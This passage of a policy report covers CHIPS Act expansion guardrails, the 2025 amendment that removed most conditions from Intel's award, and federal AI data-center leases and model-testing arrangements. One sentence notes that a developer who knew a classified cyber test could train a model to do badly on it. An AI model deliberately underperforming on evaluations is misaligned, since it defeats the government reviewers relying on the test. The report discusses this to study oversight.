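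### The December 2023 correction

The September rule contained a serious mistake in its definition of material expansion. The proposal had defined the term as growth in the capacity of "a facility", which could be old or new, but Commerce changed this to "an existing facility". Read literally, the new text restricted adding a production line that raised an old Chinese plant's capacity by 6 percent, but not building a new factory in China.

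Commerce fixed this on December 28, 2023, with a second rule, also titled *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). It kept the 5 percent test for existing plants and added "any construction of a new facility for semiconductor manufacturing". The faulty definition had been in force for 34 days. A company relying on it would have had a weak case, because the statute prohibits expansion in general and Commerce had assumed in its published explanation of the September rule that new factories were covered. NIST noted that commenters had also read the limit this way.

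Commerce made the correction without asking for public comment. Rules about grants are exempt from the usual notice requirements, and Congress had separately exempted the expansion limit. These exemptions let officials close the gap quickly, but a future administration could also use them to loosen the definition. It could, for instance, raise the threshold from 5 percent to 15 and argue that Congress never said what "material" meant. Excluding new factories from the definition altogether would be much harder, since they are what Congress most plainly prohibited.

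### A new production line in China

Suppose a company has a $2 billion award and an existing plant in China that makes 40-nanometer logic chips. The award agreement records the plant's capacity as 400,000 wafer starts a year. In the third year, the company plans to add a production line with a capacity of 30,000.

The new line would raise capacity by 7.5 percent, so it is a material expansion. If its cost exceeds the threshold in the award agreement, the company has to notify Commerce. But 40-nanometer chips are legacy chips, and 7.5 percent is below the 10 percent limit for existing legacy plants, so Commerce should allow the line. If the plant made advanced chips instead, the same line would be prohibited, and the company could add at most 20,000 wafer starts in ten years.

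In the seventh year, the company wants to add a second line with a capacity of 20,000. That line alone would add only 5 percent, but Commerce counts both lines against the original baseline, and together they add 12.5 percent. The plant would therefore lose its exemption as an existing facility, and the company could build the line only if the plant passed the 85 percent test.

Suppose the plant sells $1 billion worth of chips a year, all to manufacturers in China. Chips worth $780 million go into products that people use in China, and the rest leave the country inside exported appliances. The plant fails at 78 percent, but it would have passed either test the industry proposed, since 78 percent is above 70 and the company ships all of its chips to Chinese addresses.

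The company could shrink the second line to 9,000 wafer starts, which would keep total growth at 9.75 percent. It could also try to negotiate a mitigation agreement, drop the plan, or build the line anyway and risk having to repay the $2 billion. If the line would earn $150 million in profit and Commerce were certain to find out about it, the company would lose money on average if the chance of having to repay the full amount were above 7.5 percent. The guardrail can therefore deter a visible expansion even if the company doubts that Commerce would demand repayment.

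The soft budget constraint could still weaken the threat of a clawback if the company's American factory were half built. However, NIST expected chip makers to finish their American plants even after a clawback, because they would already have spent heavily and promised capacity to customers. If so, the problem should be smaller here than in many subsidy programs. But a company that had put up the building and not yet ordered the machines could more credibly threaten to abandon the plant.

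### The enforcement record

As of late 2026, no guardrail violation, mitigation agreement or clawback appears to have become public, and Commerce does not appear to have published how many notices it has received. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October 2025, rules out exemptions and special licenses but says Commerce will consider mitigation agreements "where feasible". The government kept both guardrails in Intel's award when it removed most of the award's other conditions in 2025.

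The lack of a public case is fairly good evidence that Commerce has not recovered a large award under the guardrails, because a company that owed the government hundreds of millions of dollars would probably have to tell its investors. It is also decent evidence that no recipient has openly built a prohibited factory. Such a project takes several years and a lot of expensive equipment, and NIST thought it unlikely that the trade press would miss one.

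Smaller or less visible events could easily have stayed secret. The U.S. Code prohibits Commerce from publishing information derived from the records that companies submit, except in legal proceedings, in reports to Congress or with the company's consent. Commerce must notify the relevant congressional committees within 60 days of finding a violation of the expansion limit, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish that notification. If a company negotiates mitigation before it builds, there may be no violation to report. The public therefore might not learn how many notices Commerce received from companies, how many it rejected or how often it softened the terms.

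Breaches of the research and licensing limit would be even harder to notice. Two companies can share know-how under a private contract without building anything, and a recipient has no general duty to notify Commerce before signing such a contract. The absence of a case is therefore weaker evidence of compliance with this limit than with the expansion limit.

Commerce expected little enforcement work. NIST estimated that the rule might affect fewer than ten companies with plants in countries of concern, and it planned for at most ten notices a year. Four officials would each spend 20 hours on a notice, at a total cost of about $110,000 a year. NIST predicted "few, if any" violations because companies would fear losing their awards and damaging their reputations.

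Even full compliance wouldn't prove that the guardrails changed what companies did. American export controls already restricted advanced chip making in China, and some recipients may never have planned to expand there. To measure the guardrails' effect, researchers would need to know which projects companies dropped or reduced after talking to Commerce, and those conversations are mostly confidential.

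The record is also short, because TSMC's ten-year expansion limit lasts until November 2034 and only two years of it had passed by late 2026. The government could still withhold payments for at least part of those two years.

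## How Intel's CHIPS award lost most of its conditions in 2025

On November 25, 2024, the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $7.865 billion toward chip factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. Nine months later, after a change of government, the two sides removed most of the award's conditions and Intel gave the government a large block of shares. The statutory guardrails remained, and because they had been in the same contract as the deleted terms, the award allows an unusually direct comparison between statutory and negotiated conditions.

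### What Commerce added to the law

The CHIPS Act requires recipients to make commitments to workers and communities but leaves most of the details to the Commerce Department. In its February 2023 notice inviting applications, Commerce said it would consider applicants' hiring plans, employee services, community investments and use of small or disadvantaged suppliers, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Semiconductors* (2026). Commerce then negotiated specific terms with each company.

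Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) tied payments to milestones, and Intel would lose a payment if it missed the milestone's due date. If Intel missed a project's final deadline, Commerce could demand back some or all of what it had paid for that project, but no more than 20 percent if Commerce expected Intel to finish within another year.

Intel also had to share profits. If the cumulative cash flow from its projects in Arizona, New Mexico or Ohio passed a set threshold, it owed the government a percentage of the excess, with the total capped at 75 percent of what the government had paid for that project. The thresholds and percentages are confidential. According to GAO, Commerce wanted to encourage honest forecasts and didn't expect to make money this way. A company that expects a $3 billion profit might predict $2 billion to seem to need a larger subsidy, but profit sharing makes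 that understatement expensive later. By July 2025, Commerce had negotiated profit-sharing terms for 27 of its 40 projects.

The workforce terms were more detailed but often less binding. Intel said it intended to employ about 6,200 people across the projects and promised to make reasonable efforts to have apprentices do 15 percent of the construction work outside Ohio. It agreed to work in good faith toward childcare benefits, including a trial stipend of $200 a month for families of hourly workers. Commerce set aside $65 million of the award for training and other workforce programs.

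Other terms resembled the oversight that governments now ask of AI companies. Intel had to maintain plans for cybersecurity, insider threats and supply chain risks, and it could not knowingly install complete chip-making machines from foreign entities of concern. Commerce could inspect Intel's sites and records. Intel also promised to spend at least $35 billion on research in the United States from 2024 through 2028.

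### The August 2025 amendment

The parties signed the amendment on August 27, 2025, and Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, includes the full text. The most important change redefined a completed project. Intel had originally needed to meet each project's required milestones. Under the amendment, all six projects would be complete once Intel had spent a combined $7.865 billion on eligible costs since February 2023. Intel certified that it had already spent that much, so Commerce treated every project as complete from the day of the amendment, as GAO later confirmed, although some of the original milestones were still unmet.

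The amendment also let Intel move money between projects, as long as no project received more than $3 billion. Intel could use all $1.5 billion of the Ohio money in other states. The parties then deleted the profit-sharing clause, the conditions for each payment, and whole annexes on program requirements, construction wages, reporting and workforce funding.

| Term | November 2024 agreement | After the amendment |
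|---|---|---|
| Payment | After each milestone | Remaining $5.695 billion at once |
| Completion | Required milestones for each project | $7.865 billion in combined spending |
| Upside sharing | Three of the four states | Removed |
| Stock buybacks | Almost none for two years, then limits for three | No use of award money |
| Dividends | None for two years, then limits for three | No use of award money |
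| Workforce and childcare | Detailed commitments | Only what the law requires |
| Security plans and equipment ban | Required | Removed |
| Reporting and inspection | Regular reports, access to sites and records | Only the guardrails' own notice and record-keeping duties |
| Sale of Intel or its foundry business | Possible repayment unless the buyer met set conditions | No control by prohibited persons or foreign entities of concern, until completion |
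| Guardrails | In force | In force |

Several of the surviving terms are weaker than they look. Commerce can act if Intel becomes a foreign entity of concern or breaks the worker commitments required by the CHIPS Act, but only during the "Period of Performance". That period ends when the projects are complete, and Commerce already considered them complete. On a plain reading, both protections expired almost as soon as the parties agreed to keep them. Intel still lists the change-of-control limit among the remaining restrictions.

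The worker commitments are an exception to the idea that statutory conditions last. Congress required companies to make them, but Commerce could shorten the period in which it would enforce them, which it could not do with the ten-year expansion limit. A statutory condition may therefore also need a fixed term.

The limits on buybacks and dividends also loosened. The 2024 limits had applied to all of Intel's money, but the remaining ban, which comes from the CHIPS Act, covers only award money. Intel had already spent the full amount of the award on eligible factory costs, so it can attribute the government's money to those costs and buy back shares with other cash.

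The parties deleted the whole annex, which contained both the security plans and the childcare benefits. Nothing in the amendment suggests that either side considered the cybersecurity terms harmful. Grouping them with contested social terms may have made them easier to remove.

The guardrails' notice, record-keeping and review rules still apply. But the contract no longer gives officials a general right to visit Intel's sites or examine its books, which could make a breach of the research and licensing limit harder to find.

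### Which repayment terms survived

Intel announced on August 22 that the clawback and profit-sharing terms attached to its earlier $2.2 billion in payments would end, to create "permanency of capital". A week later, it told investors that a breach of its remaining duties could still lead to "potential repayment of some or all of the awards". The two statements mostly concern different clawbacks, so they conflict less than they seem to.

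The amendment ended the clawbacks that Commerce had negotiated to make sure Intel built and kept the factories. The parties did not change the guardrail clawbacks, which come from the CHIPS Act. If Intel built a prohibited factory in China, it could still owe the government the full $7.865 billion, including the money it received before the amendment. Commerce can also act if Intel uses award money for an ineligible purpose.

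Commerce formally kept one negotiated clawback, the right to recover money if Intel missed a project's final deadline. The parties deleted the schedule that contained the original deadlines but kept the deadlines themselves. Intel could no longer miss one, however, because it had already completed every project under the new definition.

The parties may have kept this clause for a legal reason. Under the U.S. Code, Commerce can waive clawback terms for a delayed project only after formally determining that the company could not have foreseen or controlled the cause, and after notifying Congress. Intel's 2024 contract required the same procedure for any change to a final deadline. The parties instead redefined completion, which had much the same effect as a waiver without changing the dates.

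### What the government received

The government agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion, for a 9.9 percent stake. All of the money came from earlier awards. About $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of the CHIPS award, and Intel received it at once. The other $3.2 billion came from an award under Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for defense and intelligence agencies. Intel placed the shares for this portion in escrow, and the government receives them as it makes the Secure Enclave payments.

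Before the amendment, Commerce still held 72 percent of the CHIPS award. That money was its best means of enforcing the milestones, and Commerce gave up all of it in one day.

The government's stake gave it little control over Intel in return. Intel describes the government as a passive owner with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Although it is now one of Intel's largest shareholders, its shares give it no special right to demand reports or inspect factories, which it could do as a funder.

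The government did receive a five-year warrant, an option to buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. It can exercise the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for Intel and other companies, falls below 51 percent. At Intel's July 2026 share price of $102.99, the government would gain about $20 billion, largely at the expense of other shareholders, so Intel has a strong reason to keep majority ownership of the foundry. The warrant replaces part of the old change-of-control clause with a penalty that rises with the share price.

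### The arguments over the exchange

Granted AI's *The CHIPS Act Renegotiation*, a vendor's blog post, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick making the government's case: "We should get an equity stake for our money." If taxpayers help finance a company's recovery, they should benefit when it succeeds. Intel also had a reasonable argument that money a company may have to repay is less useful for a long investment, especially if a weak market could cause it to miss a deadline.

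The government's stake in Intel was worth about $44.6 billion by July 15, 2026, according to GAO. The paper gain of nearly $36 billion exceeds all the direct funding that Commerce has awarded to 24 companies under the program. Upside sharing, which was capped, could have returned at most about $4.5 billion from Intel. But the government could also have lost money on the stake, and a good return doesn't show that Intel built more chip factories than it would have under the original terms.

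Critics can reply that the government could have asked for shares without giving up its oversight. Intel might have refused, since it already had a contract for the money. The amendment describes the revised terms as "partial consideration" for the shares, meaning part of what Intel got in return. The need for Intel's agreement explains why the government had to give up something, but not why it had to give up the security plans and inspections, which probably cost Intel much less than the milestones and profit sharing.

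The exchange also affects future applicants. Upside sharing encourages honest forecasts only if companies expect the government to keep it in place until they make the profits. A company that has seen Intel negotiate its way out can again understate its prospects, expecting to do the same.

Another objection is that the government is less likely to punish Intel now that it owns part of the company. This would worsen the soft budget constraint, though perhaps not by much. At the July 2026 share price, Intel was worth about $450 billion, so repaying the entire CHIPS award would cost it less than 2 percent of its value. The government would recover $7.865 billion and lose about $800 million on its shares. The conflict of interest would be more serious if a public finding about China caused the share price to fall sharply, because a drop of 18 percent would cost the government more than it recovered.

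### Legal questions

The contract was easy to change. Commerce had used a form of agreement that lets the Secretary choose appropriate terms, and most amendments needed only both parties' signatures.

Commerce's authority to take shares is less clear. The CHIPS Act authorizes direct funding, loans and loan guarantees, but it doesn't list share purchases. Intel called the deal an investment in its common stock. Under the amendment, however, the money remains a CHIPS award, and Intel gives the shares in exchange for better terms. Commerce can therefore argue that it paid an authorized grant and negotiated for the shares in return. Intel warned investors that Congress, a court or the executive branch might still find part of the transaction "unauthorized, void or voidable".

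*Title 15* of the U.S. Code requires Commerce to notify Congress at least 15 days before committing to a CHIPS grant of more than $10 million. Intel closed the deal five days after announcing it. The timing would matter if the amendment were a new commitment and Commerce had not notified Congress earlier, but Commerce could reasonably describe the amendment as faster payment under an existing commitment.

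The redefinition of completion is probably more vulnerable to challenge. An opponent could argue that Commerce effectively waived the completion clawback without finding that unforeseeable events had delayed the projects. Commerce could answer that it wrote the original definition and was free to revise it. Even a successful challenge might not restore the old conditions, because the parties deleted a clause that would have revived Intel's duties if the government had to return something Intel had paid under the agreement.

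### Did the awards carry too many conditions?

Some critics had argued since 2023 that Commerce was using chip subsidies for too many purposes. The columnist Ezra Klein called this approach "everything-bagel liberalism". On this view, each condition may be worthwhile, but together they slow construction and raise costs, so the government risks failing at its main goal.

The program was slow to start. The CHIPS Act became law in August 2022, and the Commerce Department made its first award in September 2024. Intel waited about 16 months from its first application to its final award, eight of them after the preliminary terms, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with Intel* (2024). By January 2025, another 12 companies had preliminary agreements but no final award, according to the Congressional Research Service.

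The conditions can't explain all of that delay. GAO notes that Commerce first had to create an office, consult the industry, develop a strategy and review applications. Any program giving billions of dollars to individual companies would also have to check their finances and construction plans. The dates alone don't show how many of Intel's 16 months were spent on the childcare requirement and how many on the budget for a factory in Ohio.

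The direct cost of the childcare terms was small. If all of the roughly 6,200 workers Intel planned for its projects had received the $200 monthly stipend, it would have cost about $15 million a year, or 0.2 percent of the award. Critics could fairly answer that the greater burden is the staff time needed to negotiate, document and review every promise. But Intel's stated reason for wanting a new deal was the security of its capital, so the clawbacks and profit sharing probably burdened it more than the much-criticized social terms did.

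Construction under the other awards also gives the critics limited support. By April 2026, companies other than Intel had completed 24 milestones, all before their contractual due dates and about half on or before their planned dates. Another nine were behind plan. Because the due dates allow more time than the plan, this record shows that the conditions didn't stop companies from building, but some projects might have moved faster without them.

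The change of approach also did not produce an obvious surge in awards. Commerce funded 40 projects between September 2024 and January 2025, then nine between August 2025 and mid-July 2026. The comparison favors the earlier period because it followed two years of preparation, and much of the money was gone by the time it ended. Still, these figures give little support to critics who expected simpler terms to speed up the program.

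### Equity in later awards

Other companies also got new terms. From January 2025 through April 2026, Commerce amended the awards of 14 companies, according to GAO. It changed workforce terms for nine of them, including by removing childcare requirements. Commerce also removed upside sharing from two projects and revised it for a third. One company besides Intel gave the government a warrant to buy shares.

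Another company moved the deadlines for two projects, including their clawback dates, and now expects to finish each two years later than planned. It told GAO that it wanted to add a project elsewhere that it could open sooner. The clawback on a delayed project can legally be waived only for events the company could not control. A preference for a different site is hard to describe that way, though the change may be a sensible use of public money.

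When deciding the size of new awards, Commerce began to consider how much equity a company would offer. USA Rare Earth, which makes metals and magnets, gave the government $277 million in equity for $277 million in direct funding, plus warrants worth about $302 million for a $1.3 billion loan. Vulcan Elements and affiliates of Crucible Metals also gave equity. GAO does not list the other two new recipients, Bosch and Powerex, among the companies that gave equity, so the term appears to have been common but not universal.

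Commerce went further with its research money, announcing in September 2025 that recipients might have to provide equity, warrants, royalties or rights to intellectual property. Its next three research awards, worth $900 million, all included equity, and it plans the same for nine quantum computing awards worth about $2 billion. In July 2026 it signed seven more letters of intent for up to $874 million, as Jamison reported in *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives* (2026).

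A company could give the government a tenth of its shares and still have no obligation to test a product or admit an inspector, so equity is not a substitute for oversight conditions. The government could ask for both, but Intel's award shows that it may also drop conditions in exchange for equity.

In August 2026, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General began reviewing whether CHIPS recipients had spent their money properly (*Audit of NIST’s Oversight of Semiconductor Incentives Program Disbursements*, 2026). Spending the money on eligible uses is one of the few duties Intel still has.

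### The canceled research center

Intel had also promised to join the National Semiconductor Technology Center for at least five years. Congress had required Commerce to create this research consortium, and Commerce had awarded $7.4 billion to a new nonprofit, Natcast, to run it. Natcast signed up 200 companies and universities as members and began setting up research facilities.

In August 2025, the same month as the Intel amendment, Commerce told Natcast that its agreement was void because the government had violated federal law by establishing the nonprofit. Natcast laid off its staff and closed in September. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid, but $64.1 million had already gone to outside parties for costs such as leases. In April 2026, Commerce announced that it would run the center itself. GAO found that Commerce still lacked a detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements.

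The cancellation shows that a signed agreement offers limited protection. A new administration can challenge the legality of the original deal instead of looking for a breach, and a later one could try the same argument against the government's Intel shares. The statute didn't protect the center's funding either, because Congress had required a center but had not required Commerce to keep Natcast as the operator.

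Commerce also stopped paying one company under a separate program for chip packaging research. The company kept meeting its milestones without being paid from May 2025 until February 2026, then stopped work. Milestone payments give the government leverage only if companies trust it to pay when they meet the milestones. Companies that don't trust it will want their money up front, leaving the government less to withhold.

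## Federal land for AI data centers in exchange for model testing

On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which offered companies federal land for AI data centers if they agreed to government evaluations of the models there. The CHIPS Act had similarly attached conditions to subsidies for chip makers. But the terms of the land offer were not set by statute, and nobody had yet signed a contract containing them.

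The order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to each look for at least three suitable sites by the end of February 2025. They were to hold a competition in the spring and announce the winners by June 30. Winners could then apply to lease a site and would own what they built on it. The offer was for "frontier" data centers, meaning those that could develop a model roughly as good as the best of its time.

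Companies had to pay fair market value for the land, along with the cost of environmental reviews, new transmission lines and eventual decommissioning. In return they would get a large site with good access to power lines, and agencies under orders to approve construction quickly. Because the deal included no grant, the government would have had no money to claw back if a company broke the conditions. Its main sanction would have been to end the lease, which few officials would have wanted to do once the company had a data center worth billions of dollars on the site.

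### The ten lease terms

Section 4 of the order listed ten terms for the leases. Four of them served AI oversight at least in part.

| Lease term | What the company would have had to do | AI oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Aim to start building by January 1, 2026, and reach full capacity by the end of 2027 | No |
| Clean power | Obtain enough new clean generation to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour | No |
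| Costs | Pay every cost of the project, including the land | No |
| Security | Follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply chain security, including protection of model weights | Yes |
| Model evaluation | Sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute on research and evaluations | Yes |
| Investors | Report sources of capital and limit the role of any that officials consider a security risk | Partly |
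| National security use | Join recurring assessments of models developed on the site, and offer the government access to them at market rates or better | Partly |
| Spare computing | Plan to offer capacity not needed for frontier training to startups and small firms | No |
| Other clean energy | Explore options such as geothermal power, long-duration storage and waste heat | No |
| American chips | Buy a share of advanced chips made in the United States, or plan to qualify them for use | No |

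Labor standards were not among the ten. Applicants had to submit plans on matters such as prevailing wages, registered apprentices and project labor agreements, and officials would weigh those plans when choosing winners. But the order didn't require the departments to write the plans into the leases, so a company could have won partly on its labor promises and then had no specific duty to keep them unless officials chose to add one.

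The departments also had some freedom over the ten terms, because the order directed them to require each one only as far as their legal authority and the national interest allowed. A Secretary who thought a testing duty would drive away a valuable bidder could have used that wording to leave the duty out.

### How the testing term would have worked

The AI Safety Institute was a Commerce Department body that tested advanced models. It has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the lease, the data center's owner or operator would sign a memorandum of understanding with the institute to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of models, so that officials could assess national security risks and other significant risks.

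The term covered any model that a company developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site. If a company had trained a model on private land in Texas and then served it to customers from a federal site, the institute could have evaluated that model too. A company would probably want to run its best models in its newest data center, so a lease on one site could have opened much of its work to testing. The company could still have kept a sensitive model off the site to avoid this testing.

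The order gave much less detail about what the evaluations would involve. It set no minimum standard for models and no deadline for giving evaluators access, and it did not let the institute delay a release. On Bulfone and colleagues' scale, this was a very soft-coded condition. A company's clearest duty was to sign the memorandum, and one that signed but then provided slow or limited access might not have broken its lease.

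The institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover every leading developer or provide for public transparency about the tests. The land offer would have extended testing to developers that wanted a site, but it did not require anyone to publish results.

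The security term was firmer, closer to the hard-coded end of the scale. The institute and its parent agency, NIST, would choose standards that leaseholders had to follow. The Defense Department had a year to issue regulations on protecting computing hardware at its sites, with "appropriate penalties", and the Energy Department was to impose much the same rules on its own land.

### The end of the offer after 190 days

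President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, in a single sentence of Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). His administration had been responsible for carrying out the order for 184 of the 190 days it was in effect.

No company appears to have signed a lease containing the testing term by then. The order called for a competition to open by March 31, but in April the Energy Department was still asking industry for ideas about developing its land, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It did not request offers for its site in Paducah, Kentucky, until November. The Defense Department had its own sites, so Energy's timetable doesn't rule out a lease there. But even if Defense had chosen winners by the June 30 deadline, a company would have had only 23 days to apply for a lease, negotiate it and sign.

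The original timetable was probably too ambitious for any administration. It allowed three months between opening the competition and choosing the winners. The Energy Department later took about eight months to do this at Paducah, even under a president who wanted data centers built quickly.

The delay mattered because a signed lease, like a signed CHIPS award, would have outlasted the order behind it. The Trump administration might well have agreed to drop the testing requirement, as it later dropped Intel's security plans, but it would have had to deal with each company separately. With no leases in place, it could end the requirement with one sentence.

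The White House justified the revocation in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), by objecting to "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). The clean power term was demanding, but the complaint about diversity fits the text less well. None of the ten lease terms concerned diversity, although the selection criteria referred to labor standards from an earlier Biden order. The White House may also have disliked the testing term, but the fact sheet's summary of the revocation doesn't mention it. As in Intel's award, an oversight duty disappeared along with social and environmental terms that drew more criticism.

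Executive Order 14318 offers companies more than the order it replaced. It directs the Commerce Department to start an initiative that could provide loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. A data center can qualify if, for example, its sponsor commits at least $500 million or it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power. The order also presumes that federal aid below half of a project's cost does not give the government enough control to trigger a full environmental review. A company could therefore receive a grant covering 40 percent of a data center's cost and have a good chance of avoiding that review, without having to give the government access to its models.

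The new order neither requires nor prohibits a testing condition. It directs the Interior and Energy Departments to offer "appropriate authorizations" for their sites and allows the Defense Department to lease land competitively, subject to security considerations. Officials could negotiate a testing clause into a lease.

### The terms at Paducah

In July 2026, the Energy Department announced the companies it chose for Paducah, a former uranium enrichment site. The investment company Brookfield will develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt data center campus, and NextEra Energy will build the power supply, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The companies plan to invest more than $100 billion of private money and finish construction in 2031.

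The published terms concern electricity and jobs. NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage, so that the site can send surplus power to the regional grid. The Department of Energy expects about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. In its announcement, the department does not mention evaluating models or protecting their weights. This is only modest evidence that the lease lacks such conditions, since a press release can leave out security terms, but an administration that had won a testing commitment for a $100 billion project would have had some reason to mention it.

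Biden's 2025 order asked applicants how they would avoid raising other customers' electricity bills, and the Paducah project follows a White House pledge with the same purpose. The order's clean power requirement did not carry over, since ordinary gas plants would not have met it. Voters notice their electricity bills, so a president of either party has a reason to keep them low, but model testing has no obvious group of voters behind it.

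The choice of Brookfield also exposes a weakness in the 2025 testing term. The memorandum was for the owner or operator of a data center, but at a site like Paducah the operator may only rent space and power to an AI developer. An operator can't give evaluators access to a model that belongs to its tenant. To work there, a testing duty would also have to be in the tenant's contract, just as the Energy Department's clause on "unbiased" AI extends to subcontractors.

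### Testing by request

The Trump administration returned to model testing in 2026 without offering land or money for it. Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but canceled hours beforehand, saying he did not want to "get in the way" of the American lead in AI (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, attributes the cancellation to concerns reportedly raised by David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser. The draft had given the government up to 90 days to review a model. After industry objections, the order Trump signed on June 2 allowed up to 30 days.

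Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to create a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore end before the release to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer.

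| | Land offer of January 2025 | Voluntary review of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | AI Safety Institute | NSA and other agencies |
| Models covered | Any model at the site | Models above a classified cyber threshold |
| Risks considered | National security and other significant risks | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Time for review | Not specified | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
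| What the developer gets | A federal site | Government assessments and help choosing partners |
| How to refuse | Build elsewhere | Decline to take part |

The 2026 order is more specific about timing but covers fewer risks. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had only average hacking ability might never reach the threshold. The order also says that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

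The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) emphasizes that the order creates a lasting system for reviewing models, even though participation is voluntary. Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, objected that companies could continue to release powerful models under the order, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to find the risks.

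### How voluntary the review has been

Within weeks, the government obtained cooperation in other ways. In mid-June, Anthropic took its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline to comply with a directive barring foreign nationals from using them, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). On June 26, the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The same day, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 administration-approved customers.

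The Commerce Department lifted the export restrictions on both Anthropic models on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then, OpenAI, Google and other companies were submitting models for review, and the White House was urging Meta to join them, according to Hale (2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

OpenAI may have had its own reasons to accept a slow release, and it said it wanted stronger safeguards for a more capable model. But it had also just seen the government force a competitor's products off the market. The ban on licensing in Executive Order 14409 did not protect against this, because it limits only what that order authorizes, and the Commerce Department used export restrictions instead.

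This gave the government far more leverage than a land lease would have, because a developer can turn down a federal site and build elsewhere but can't easily refuse an export restriction on its best model. However, companies and the public had little idea what rules the government was applying. Representative Lori Trahan complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models. The cybersecurity expert Alex Stamos said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action that shut down Fable 5. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

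A published framework might have answered some of these complaints. The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized one, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still secret on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). There are good reasons to classify a test of hacking skills, since a developer who knew its contents could train a model to do badly on it. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the procedure, such as who can request a delay and how a company can appeal. Without that information, outsiders can't judge how often a review has changed a release.

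In late September, after AI agents had caused several security incidents, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a broader pledge. The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" called for internal controls, independent audits and review by a board committee. The White House announced no way to enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

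The companies added deadlines to their commitments in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the end of 2026, each is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The commitments remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The deadlines should still make failures easier to notice, such as a company not hiring an auditor by the end of the year.

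### Proposals for firmer terms

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposes adding published standards and outside assessors to the voluntary system. Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, to assess the evaluation standards, but government agencies would still make the final decisions.

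These centers don't depend on AI developers for money, and they already have secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department. Liu concedes that another assessor would add time and cost. The centers' independence is also limited, because the NSA is part of the department that would appoint them. They would be well placed to resist pressure from OpenAI, but less able to resist pressure from the Defense Department for a particular answer.

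Liu's other recommendation is closer to a condition on public support. NIST would publish criteria for becoming a "trusted partner", and a bank or power company would have to meet them to get early access to the strongest models through the government's program. This could improve security at the companies using the models, but it would not give developers a new reason to submit their models for testing, because the benefit goes to the developers' customers.

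Some members of Congress want to require testing by law instead. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers transparency, assessment and security testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. But Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, according to Duball.

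Agencies could still set conditions through their existing purchasing and financing powers. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, tells national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Agencies could require vendors to pass tests for these qualities before a sale. The Commerce Department could also attach security standards or model evaluations to the loans and grants mentioned in Executive Order 14318, wherever the law authorizing the funding lets it set terms.

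### Whether companies would decline the offer

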